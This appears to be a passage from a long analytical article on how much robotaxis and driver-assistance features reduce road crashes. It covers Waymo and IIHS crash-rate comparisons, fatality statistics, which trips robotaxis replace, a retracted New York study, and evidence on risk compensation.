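| Unreported human crashes | Raises the human injury rate by 47% | Leaves out minor robotaxi crashes |
| Human comparison | Counties, weighted by where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas, unweighted |
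| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 against 3.77 | 0.28 against 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

Much of the gap between 82% and 68% exists because the studies measure different outcomes. The 68% figure includes crashes that damaged only property, and Waymo's advantage is smaller for those. The two studies agree almost exactly on injuries, although this is partly coincidence. Waymo counts slight injuries that IIHS leaves out and adjusts the human rate upwards, so both of its rates are about two and a half times those in the IIHS study.

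The studies' results differ most for San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in all police-reportable crashes. Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 2.40. But the human rate covers an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo was driving roughly within San Francisco County. Chen and colleagues put the county's human crash rate in 2022 at 5.86, or 8.08 after weighting by location. Waymo's rate is 73% below the first figure and 81% below the second. Teoh and colleagues recognise the mismatch and defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison that is easy to define. The county is the better choice for estimating how often human drivers would have crashed on the streets Waymo used.

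IIHS reported a robotaxi crash rate in Austin 4% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, and with one crash fewer, the reported rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo's later data for Austin, covering 21.1 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline.

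The IIHS method has a weakness that could have favoured Waymo. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether each federal report mentioned police involvement. The reports mentioned it for 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 68% of the reportable ones. The researchers conclude that their method was, if anything, biased against the robotaxis.

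The totals suggest otherwise, because the first group had so many crashes. Those percentages, applied to Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, give about 83 with police involvement, compared with the 64 that the researchers counted. Using 83 would reduce the 68% to about 59%. Jang had a language model apply a similar test, and it rejected 240 of 512 crashes in which the report named a police agency. The company's description had left out the police in nearly all of those 240. Police may attend a robotaxi crash that they would otherwise ignore, so 59% is probably too low.

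Both studies rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, so their agreement isn't evidence that those figures are accurate. Only a very large error would matter much, though. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the injury reduction would still be about 80%.

Jang's study provides some evidence that doesn't require mileage data. It covers the more serious rear-end crashes. When both drivers are human, each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio is one to one. Driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. This ratio could mislead if robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often. But Teoh and colleagues estimated that drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

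### Better drivers and newer cars

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", and that it is also legitimate to compare the robotaxi with how well a person could drive.

Waymo has made that comparison in simulation, using a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that the company's system avoided collisions better than this model did. Nobody can turn the model into an ordinary crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive. To match Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, such drivers would need a rate 82% below the average for the same streets, or 74% below it without the correction for unreported crashes.

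Some of the benefit may also come from newer vehicles with better brakes and warning systems. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this using liability claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These newer cars therefore had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, which explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims also depend on who was to blame, so they are a narrower measure than crash rates.

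The relevant baseline for net harm is the driving that would have taken place without robotaxis, including its real share of drunk drivers and old cars. An attentive driver is a good standard for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as it should, but most avoided crashes would have involved less careful people. If robotaxis mainly replace professional drivers, the citywide average may also be the wrong baseline.

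### Deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles produce few of them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Setting this equal to 5% gives:

*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 3.0 ÷ *r*

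The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of meeting that requirement. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, give a rate of 1.20 for 2024, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles.

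Waymo has now driven about this far, and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. The human statistics include vehicles that weren't at fault too, so a fair comparison has to count this crash.

Waymo does not publish a separate total for fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths and contains about 3 crashes through June 2026, so at most about 3 were fatal, not counting any still awaiting a police report. The table extends the RAND calculation to each possible number of fatal crashes.

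| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The national death rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo because it counts people killed, while Waymo's figures count vehicles in crashes, and because it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer match. On surface streets in the four urban areas they studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

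With one fatal crash, Waymo's highest plausible rate would be below 2.2. With two it would be slightly above, and with three well above. A single crash could therefore determine whether the data show that Waymo reduces deaths. The benchmark is also too imprecise for such a close comparison, because nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower streets probably have fewer deaths per mile. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) provides local figures for 50 urban areas, which should allow a better comparison.

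Earlier data were even less informative. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, so even at the human rate there was about a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

The large fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, though the RAVE checklist warns against assuming that crashes of different severity have the same causes. Waymo has simulated its system in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they can't reveal a new kind that only a robotaxi would cause.

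Measuring the death rate precisely will take far longer than showing that it is below the human rate. Analysts would need about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20% either way, which means 8.8 billion miles of driving at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in June. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years. Expanding the fleet would shorten that time, but the estimate would require even more miles if the cars' death rate is lower than 1.09.

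## Working out what the AI replaces: robotaxi trips

Waymo gets its figure of 841 fewer injury crashes by assuming that, without its cars, people would have driven the same 271.3 million miles. They would probably have driven fewer. Some passengers would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, and robotaxis drive empty to pick up passengers, which private cars don't do. If no car would otherwise have driven most of the robotaxis' miles, robotaxis can crash less often per mile than people do and still add crashes to a city.

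The effect on the city's crashes depends on what each ride replaces:

change in crashes = (robotaxi miles × robotaxi crash rate) − sum over replaced modes of (miles replaced × that mode's crash rate)

In the identity for net harm, the first part is D and the sum is R. A ride that replaces a private car trip adds to both D and R, while a ride that would not otherwise have happened adds only to D.

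### Empty miles

Waymo must report to California's transport regulator how far its cars drive while waiting for a request, on the way to a pick-up, and with a passenger. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, by the MIT researcher Abdelhalim, adds up these reports from August 2023 through December 2025. Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger. This averages about 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 miles without one per trip.

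The share of miles with a passenger was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew, and has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025.

Human drivers for Uber and Lyft also drive empty between fares. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), a Waymo policy manager puts the empty share for ride-hailing at about 40%. A robotaxi that replaces an Uber therefore replaces the Uber's empty miles too. People driving their own cars do much less of this, though a parent who drops a child at football practice may drive home alone.

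### The break-even share

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Dividing by 0.536, the share of miles driven with passengers, gives 1.25 crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, including crashes that happen while the cars are empty. This reduces Waymo's advantage over a private car to 67%.

The table shows the effect of a million passenger-carrying miles, depending on what they replace. It assumes that ride-hail drivers crash as often per mile as the average driver and that 40% of their miles are empty.

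| What the rides replace | Injury crashes removed | Robotaxi injury crashes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 3.77 | 1.25 | −2.52 |
| Human-driven ride-hail cars | 6.28 | 1.25 | −5.03 |
| Buses and trains that run anyway | 0 | 1.25 | +1.25 |
| No trip | 0 | 1.25 | +1.25 |

Suppose a share *f* of the passenger-carrying miles replaces average private driving and the rest replaces nothing risky. Crashes stay level when *f* × 3.77 = 1.25, which makes *f* about 33%. If fewer than a third of the miles replace private driving, injury crashes rise. This calculation makes several assumptions:

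- The share of miles with a passenger in California also holds for the other states where Waymo operates. California has only 55% of the miles behind the 0.67.
- The mileage and crash data describe the same driving. In fact, Abdelhalim's data end in December 2025 and include freeways, while Waymo's crash rate runs through June 2026 and excludes them.
- The drivers whom robotaxis replace are average for the streets concerned and would have driven exactly as far as the passenger rode.
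- The other rides replace no risk at all. For public transport this is nearly right, because a bus runs its route whether or not one more person boards. It is less accurate for walking, since cars hit pedestrians.
- Everyone else on the road crashes as often as before, even if robotaxis add to the traffic.

The first problem, combining a Californian share with a national rate, makes little difference. Crash rates from California alone, weighted by Waymo's miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles, are 0.76 for Waymo and 4.82 for the benchmark, which gives a break-even share of 29%.

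The choice of city makes much more difference. The break-even share is the robotaxi's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate, divided by the share of miles with a passenger. The table shows the result for each city, using Waymo's figures and the statewide passenger share of 53.6%.

| | Injury crashes | Injury crashes, without the correction for unreported ones | Crashes with an airbag deployment |
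|---|---|---|---|
| All five cities | 33% | 49% | 34% |
| San Francisco | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 95% | 43% |

In San Francisco, robotaxis reduce injury crashes even if four rides in five replace nothing risky. In Los Angeles, where Waymo's rate is higher and the human benchmark much lower, about two thirds of the miles have to replace human driving for robotaxis to reduce injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, that share rises to 95%, which is probably too high because people do leave some injury crashes unreported. The shares in the airbag column may also be too high, because Waymo doesn't correct its airbag benchmark, as nobody has estimated how many of those crashes go unreported.

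For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the break-even share across all five cities is only about 10%. That estimate is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, and using the top of the statistical range for that count would raise it to 28%. Robotaxis could therefore increase minor injuries in a city while reducing serious ones.

### Which trips robotaxis replace

There is much less evidence on what passengers would otherwise have done than on how often the cars crash. For *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, Streetsblog NYC asked Waymo whether it had helped any city towards eliminating serious crashes. A policy manager repeated the company's aim of getting people out of their own cars and pointed to the crash rates, but the company provided no proof that its passengers were leaving their cars at home.

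The most direct data come from emailed receipts. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo's own service in the second half of 2025, and compared them with 9,493 Uber customers in the same areas who never used it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among the Waymo users and by 13.2% among the others. If Waymo rides had mostly replaced Uber rides, the Waymo users' Uber trips should have fallen by much more than the others' did.

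The Waymo users' total rides with Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person over six months, while the other group's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. If the Waymo users' total had fallen in the same proportion, they would have taken about 20 rides. About 5 of their 25 rides therefore appear to be additional ride-hailing trips. They may not be additional travel, because they could have replaced trips by car, by train or on foot.

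The comparison is also weaker than it looks because people chose whether to try Waymo. Someone who had just sold a car, for example, might both try it and take more rides of every kind. Waymo users had already been taking 72% more Uber trips than the comparison group, so later customers may behave differently.

The location of robotaxi trips gives indirect evidence of what they replace. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco*, a project using trip data from September 2023 to August 2024, found more robotaxi trips in walkable neighbourhoods with many jobs and a mix of land uses. People there can often walk or take a bus instead, but they also take many Uber trips, and the project found that similar factors influence demand for Uber and robotaxis.

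That similarity makes human-driven ride-hailing a reasonable precedent. The San Francisco news site 48 Hills describes a study of 9,600 people in California's large urban areas who recorded their trips with an app. More than half of their ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles. The trips replaced public transport most often, and 5.8% of them would not otherwise have happened.

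If robotaxis follow the same pattern, at most about half of their passenger-carrying miles replace other car journeys. This is approximate because the study counted trips rather than miles. If exactly half replaced average private driving, a million passenger-carrying miles would remove 1.89 injury crashes and add 1.25. The net reduction would be 34%, compared with the 82% that Waymo reports per mile. In Los Angeles, the same mix would increase injury crashes by about 30%, though airbag crashes would still fall.

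Averages may understate the benefit, because some of the driving that robotaxis replace is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose a drunk driver is ten times as likely to crash as the average driver (an invented figure). If robotaxis replaced drunk drivers on 3.3% of their passenger-carrying miles, that would offset all of the robotaxis' own injury crashes. Waymo does a lot of its San Francisco driving in the evening and at night, so some of its passengers have probably been drinking. But a drinker who would otherwise have called an Uber or walked home adds nothing to this benefit. To estimate it, researchers would have to ask passengers how they would otherwise have got home, and some might not answer honestly.

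Ride-hailing also added traffic. San Francisco's latest congestion report, quoted in Streetsblog NYC, attributes about half of the increase in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing. According to the report, it is reasonable to expect that robotaxis may be adding traffic in a similar way. This is inferred from the earlier services, not measured for Waymo.

### Why city totals don't settle it

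Streetsblog NYC also counts total harm, which is in principle the right measure. Recorded traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. (The article gives the increase in injuries as 2.6%, but it is 0.4%.) If Waymo is much safer, one might expect the totals to have fallen.

Waymo is too small to have a visible effect on the city's yearly count of injury crashes. Suppose its cars drove 30 million miles in the city in 2025 and half of their passenger-carrying miles replaced average driving. Using the human crash rate without the correction for unreported crashes, since the count covers only recorded injuries, the city would have had about 17 fewer injury crashes. Chance alone typically moves a count of about 2,900 by about 50 from one year to the next. Even if people would have driven all of those miles, including the empty ones,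 the reduction would be only about 117.

According to SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025), the county transport authority's monitoring report, midweek traffic counts rose by 5% between 2023 and 2025 as the city recovered from the pandemic. Bus and train ridership was recovering too. More traffic would normally mean more injuries, so a flat injury total is compatible with robotaxis having slightly reduced injuries, had no effect or slightly increased them.

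If robotaxis did most of a city's driving, their effect would be easy to see, and the added miles would matter less. A University of Texas at Arlington review of 26 earlier studies found that a large shift to driverless cars would increase driving by about 6%, or a little over 5% if people shared the cars, according to Streetsblog California's *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT*. With 6% more miles at Waymo's crash rate, injury crashes would still fall by 81%. Driving would have to increase more than fivefold to cancel that reduction.

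Zipper, the Bloomberg writer, warns that enough extra driving could mean more crashes even if each robotaxi mile is safer. The arithmetic supports this concern for now, while most of a small fleet's passengers may be people who would otherwise have taken the bus or walked. It is a much weaker objection to replacing nearly all human drivers.

### Are taxi drivers the right comparison?

If robotaxis mainly replace taxis and Ubers, the relevant human crash rate is that of professional drivers. A research programme at Hunter College in New York, led by former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, made this argument in a July 2026 report with the advocacy group Open Plans. The report compared Waymo's nationwide record with that of New York's *for-hire vehicles*, meaning its taxis, Ubers and Lyfts.

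According to Open Plans' announcement of the findings, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire fleet, but its rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times as high. The magazine City Journal, which argued against the report, gives the numbers behind these claims.

| | Waymo, all cities | New York for-hire vehicles |
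|---|---|---|
| Miles | 220 million since 2020 | 1.75 billion in 2025 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 2.15 |
| Crashes with a death or serious injury | 3 | 16 |
| Those crashes per million miles | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.003–0.040 | 0.005–0.015 |

The intervals overlap, and the researchers acknowledged that the two rates could be comparable. If both fleets had the same underlying rate, about 2 of the 19 severe crashes would be expected to involve Waymo, with a 36% chance of 3 or more. The data were therefore no evidence that Waymo was worse.

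Miller (2026) objected in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three was the San Francisco crash described earlier, in which an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light. Without that crash, Waymo's rate would have been 2 in 220 million miles, the same as the for-hire rate to two significant figures. A fair comparison should still include the crash, but a finding that depends on one crash was too weak to justify the headlines it received.

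City Journal identified a more serious problem, which it credits Jonathan Nolan with finding. The researchers used a broad definition of serious injury for New York vehicles in general, including concussions and fractures, but for the for-hire fleet they used a Taxi and Limousine Commission category covering injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. As a result, they counted 3,188 severe crashes and 252 fatal ones citywide, a ratio of about 13 to 1, but 16 severe and 15 fatal crashes among for-hire vehicles, an implausible ratio of nearly 1 to 1.

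Applying the citywide ratio to the 15 fatal for-hire crashes gives about 190 severe crashes instead of 16. Waymo's rate would then be about 87% lower than the for-hire rate instead of 50% higher. This correction is rough because it assumes for-hire crashes have the same mix of severity as other crashes.

The researchers retracted the safety comparison within weeks. According to an editor's note added to Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, they did so because of discrepancies in the city's data on severe for-hire crashes and in its definitions. Their revised version, described in Nessen (2026), *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the for-hire fleet. Schwartz said the record was "not as bad as we made it sound"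 but that problems remained. He now expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers at some point.

The argument for comparing robotaxis with the drivers they replace is still good despite the retraction, and regulators could reasonably require the comparison, as Open Plans recommends. But the evidence that New York's professional drivers are much safer than other people is poor. Open Plans had called the for-hire fleet 14 times safer than the average driver, but that figure depended on the mismatched definitions. The original report found that Uber and Lyft vehicles did slightly worse on injury crashes than other New York drivers, and yellow taxis did worse still. For-hire drivers have stricter reporting requirements, which may explain some of this. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, the web page for the report, now calls Waymo's early safety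 record encouraging and still describes for-hire drivers as safer than everyday drivers.

Neither version shows how robotaxis would perform in New York. Waymo has tested only a few cars there, with a person behind the wheel, and its permit expired in March 2026. Its crash rate comes from cities with different streets and speeds, and the company warned against extrapolating from one place to another.

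### Added or replaced in New York

The retraction did not cover the report's traffic findings, which also affect the crash calculation. In California, Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, while New York's Ubers and Lyfts drive 1.49. (Abdelhalim's data imply a higher figure for Waymo, about 1.87 over the whole period and 1.8 recently.) Replacing an Uber with a robotaxi would therefore increase driving by 14.8% for the same passengers. Yellow taxis spend so much time looking for fares that they drive 2.43 miles per passenger mile, so replacing them would cut driving by about 30%.

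With the revised crash rates, a robotaxi replacing an Uber or Lyft would have 56% fewer injury crashes for the same passenger miles (0.38 × 1.148 = 0.44 times as many). This assumes that Uber and Lyft match the average for the whole for-hire fleet.

The 56% reduction could be smaller where the cars park less. Waymo's cars in California spend about 58% of their waiting time parked, and Open Plans estimates that if this fell to 33%, their empty miles would increase by 37%. The reduction would then be about 50%. Waymo's policy manager replies that New York's density would shorten the drive to the next passenger, and that more kerb space would help. Researchers at two University of California campuses modelled this at Waymo's request and found that waiting at the kerb cut empty miles by more than 60%. California's figures already include some of that benefit, because the cars there park so much.

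Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Cars Mean Way More Traffic* (2026) gives the report's estimate that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day if they replaced no existing taxi trips. Streetsblog shares a parent organisation with Open Plans. At 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, the added driving would mean about 76 more injury crashes a year, unless the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. If every ride replaced an Uber or Lyft ride, the same fleet would prevent about 98 injury crashes a year. The two effects would cancel out if 44% of rides replaced Uber or Lyft rides.

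Schwartz worries that New York will repeat what happened when Uber arrived and added many vehicles to the streets. Waymo answers that it has only about 3,500 cars nationwide, while the city has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. A small fleet limits how many crashes robotaxis can cause or prevent, but it doesn't make their rides more likely to replace Uber trips. The city could influence that through licensing, for example by allowing new robotaxis only as other for-hire vehicles leave the road.

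## Checking whether people take more risks: driver assistance

Unlike robotaxis, most new cars have a driver as well as software that warns, brakes or steers, and the driver may respond to this help by going faster or watching the road less. The resulting change in harm is B in the identity for net harm. Economists have argued about its size since the 1970s, and cars now record enough about their drivers to measure parts of it.

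### Peltzman's argument

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, about the seat belts and other equipment that US law had begun to require in new cars. Risky driving has benefits, such as getting home sooner, but it also has an expected harm, which is the chance of a crash multiplied by how much harm the crash would do. A seat belt lowers that expected harm for the wearer. People usually do more of something when its downside shrinks, so Peltzman expected better-protected drivers to take more risks. This is called risk compensation, or the *Peltzman effect*.

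From the argument, we can predict the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose a device would reduce crashes from 1,000 to 800 if everyone drove as before. The actual number of crashes depends on how much riskier people's driving becomes.

| Increase in crash risk from changed driving | Crashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | No offset |
| 10% | 880 | Partial offset |
| 25% | 1,000 | Full offset |
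| 40% | 1,120 | Reversal |

Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the rules' safety benefit, so the rules had not reduced road deaths. Some of his data also suggested that the rules had saved the lives of people in cars but increased deaths among pedestrians, who were exposed to the faster driving but not protected by seat belts.

Later researchers have found less support for a full offset. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat belt use reduced total road deaths and found no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) did find that drivers' reactions reduced the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes.

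One reason for a small offset could be that drivers don't notice changes in risk. Jin (2023) used sensor data to study people who hold a phone while driving. They used their phones just as much when bad weather made this more dangerous, and when their insurance cover changed. A single text message warning them about phone use reduced it by 15%, and the effect lasted. People who ignore bad weather may also ignore a new safety feature, although one that beeps is harder to ignore.

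### Risk compensation and inattention

Drivers can also become less careful without deciding to take a risk. *Partial automation* (Level 2) steers and controls speed continuously while a person supervises. Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and people's attention drifts. IIHS (2024) warned that these systems can cause both boredom and a false sense of security, so the same driver may pay less attention because they are bored and take more risks because they feel safe.

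The two problems need different remedies. Risk compensation can affect a whole journey, even when a feature acts only in emergencies. Inattention from supervising happens while the automation is on, so a camera that checks where the driver is looking could reduce it.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study of Volvo's Pilot Assist. The researchers linked the system to more distraction in all three groups of drivers, one of which was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. Some drivers may have saved their texting for when the system was on. If so, their total distraction rose by less than these figures suggest.

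### How driving changes

*General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings* (Yang, Agarwal and Konana, 2025) is the largest study of behaviour here, covering 195,743 cars sold by one carmaker in 2018 and 2019. It uses speed and braking data transmitted by the cars to compare those that had certain warnings with those that had none.

| Feature | Speeding events per day | Hard braking events per day |
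|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot detection | −9.34% | −6.76% |
| Lane departure and forward collision warnings | +5.34% | +5.65% |

"Speeding" here means driving more than one standard deviation above the average speed on the same stretch of road, not breaking the limit, according to New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving*.

The researchers suggest that a blind-spot light gives drivers time to think and learn from it, while an urgent alarm triggers an automatic reaction and leaves them feeling protected. They didn't observe anyone's thinking, so this is a theory. The hard braking is also ambiguous because a collision warning is supposed to make people brake, so the speeding result is better evidence of risk compensation.

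Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* reports that speeding rose by 0.32% for each extra month with the lane and collision warnings, and fell by 0.40% for each extra month with blind-spot detection. Faster drivers might have bought different cars, although the researchers controlled for vehicle features and driver demographics, but these changes over time are harder to explain by which cars people bought.

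The effect on crashes was much smaller than the effect on driving. Yang and colleagues estimated that extra hard braking reduced the safety benefit of the lane and collision warnings by 1.71%, and that extra speeding reduced it by 1.66%. New Atlas reports that collisions fell by 15% even with these changes in behaviour. Blind-spot detection had the opposite effect on behaviour, so B was negative and added to the benefit.

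Partial automation may affect speed differently. In *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025) followed 24 people for a month each, half of them in Teslas with Autopilot and half in Cadillacs with Super Cruise. On highways with the automation on, drivers stayed above the speed limit nearly three times as long each time they sped, and exceeded it by about 1.3 times as much.

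Longer spells of speeding don't necessarily mean that people wanted to take more risk. Someone driving by hand at around 70 mph in a 65 mph zone speeds up and slows down slightly, and each dip below 65 ends a spell. A car set to 70 holds that speed until something gets in its way. People may also turn the system on mainly when traffic is moving freely. The higher speeds still matter, but 24 drivers of two car models can't show how common they are.

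### Crashes in Texas

Researchers have to compare crashes to find out whether changes in drivers' behaviour cancel the benefit. Simply comparing cars that have a feature with cars that don't is unreliable, because cautious people may be more willing to pay for safety equipment.

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) dealt with this by comparing *trim levels*, the versions of a model that a carmaker sells with different equipment. They matched all cars registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police crash reports and worked out each car's trim from its identification number. The features they studied included automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead), lane departure warnings and blind-spot systems.

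The Acura MDX shows how the comparison works. Its top trim got these features in model year 2015 and its middle trim in 2018, while its lowest trim did not get them during the study. The table uses invented crash numbers for 1,000 cars of each kind.

| Model year | Crashes, top trim | Crashes, lowest trim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, neither has the features | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 2015, only the top trim has them | 34 | 50 | 0.68 |

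Comparing only the 2015 cars would overstate the features' effect as a 32% reduction in crashes. Owners of the top trim already had 20% fewer crashes in 2014 cars, perhaps because they were more careful. Dividing 0.68 by 0.80 removes that difference and gives 0.85, a reduction of 15%. The study's statistical model makes this adjustment across many car models at once, comparing cars on the road in the same calendar year.

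The method works only if the features don't attract a different kind of buyer to the top trim. In household data on more than 200,000 owners, buyers' characteristics mostly changed by less than 5% when the features arrived, but the share of Black buyers changed by close to 20%. Early and late adopters also had similar crash rates before they switched. A remaining weakness is that other equipment could have arrived in the same model year. If the 2015 top trim also got better headlights, the method would count crashes prevented by the headlights as prevented by driver assistance.

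The design removes the effect of differences between buyers but still includes drivers' reactions to the feature. If owners text more because they know what their cars can do, the police reports include the extra crashes. The estimate therefore combines the feature's direct effect (D − R) with the change in behaviour (B), which is the right quantity for net harm, but B can't be estimated separately. A 14% reduction could come from a feature that prevents 14% of crashes with no change in driving, or from one that would prevent 25% if drivers didn't take about 15% more risk.

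| Type of crash | Change with the features | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, any severity | −14% | −20% to −7% |
| Multi-vehicle, any severity | −11% | −18% to −4% |
| Single-vehicle, fatal | −32% | −46% to −14% |
| Multi-vehicle, fatal | −1% | −22% to +28% |

(The first three intervals are approximate, because they use the paper's rounded standard errors.)

These results are strong evidence against a full offset for crashes in general. Less driving doesn't explain them, since odometer readings from the 14 largest counties rule out a fall in mileage of more than 4%.

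The effect on fatal crashes between vehicles is less certain. Maheshri and colleagues point out that the features can stop a car from hitting another one but do much less to stop another car from hitting it. That is plausible, but the interval also includes a 28% increase, so the study can't rule out that riskier driving cancels the benefit in these crashes.

The researchers estimate that the features reduced Texas road deaths by 1.89% over the period, when fewer than a fifth of cars had them. Yearly totals would not have shown this effect, since actual deaths rose by 19.5%, largely because people drove about 20% more.

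### Emergency braking and continuous steering

The Texas study measured the features as a group, but they affect the driver's job differently. Automatic emergency braking acts when a crash is close and otherwise leaves the job unchanged. Partial automation changes the job from driving to supervising. IIHS notes that most people leave emergency features on all the time and turn on partial automation only occasionally.

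The largest comparison of separate features comes from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA run by the research organisation MITRE. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses data on 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 and police reports from 16 states. The table gives the reduction in the type of crash each feature is meant to prevent.

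| Feature and type of crash | All severities | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: hitting the car ahead | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Lane departure warning only: leaving the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning plus lane keeping: leaving the road | 5% | 9% | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering: leaving the road | 4% | 11% | 12% |

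Lane keeping steers a car back when it starts to drift out of its lane. Lane centering steers all the time, and partial automation combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control. Adding lane centering made little difference to the total number of road departures. It may reduce the worst ones, but the interval for the reduction in serious and fatal crashes is wide, from about 1% to 21%.

PARTS had no mileage data, so it estimated how much each group of cars drove from how often other cars hit them from behind. It then compared the groups by dividing the number of times each group hit another car by the number of times it was hit from behind. If this ratio is half as large for cars with emergency braking as for cars without it, the method gives a 50% reduction. This assumes that the features don't affect how often a car gets hit from behind, but harder braking could make those crashes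 more common.

If equipped cars were hit from behind 5% more often (an invented figure), the true reduction from emergency braking would be 47% instead of 49%, and the 5% reduction from lane keeping would almost disappear. The evidence for emergency braking is therefore much more robust. PARTS didn't know whether drivers had turned the lane features off, so these features may work better when people use them than these figures indicate.

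PARTS also gives some evidence about people outside the car, who might suffer according to Peltzman's argument. Cars whose emergency braking detects pedestrians had 8.5% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles (interval 3.6% to 13.2%). Any increase in risk-taking was apparently too small to cancel this benefit, though the same problem with the control crashes applies.

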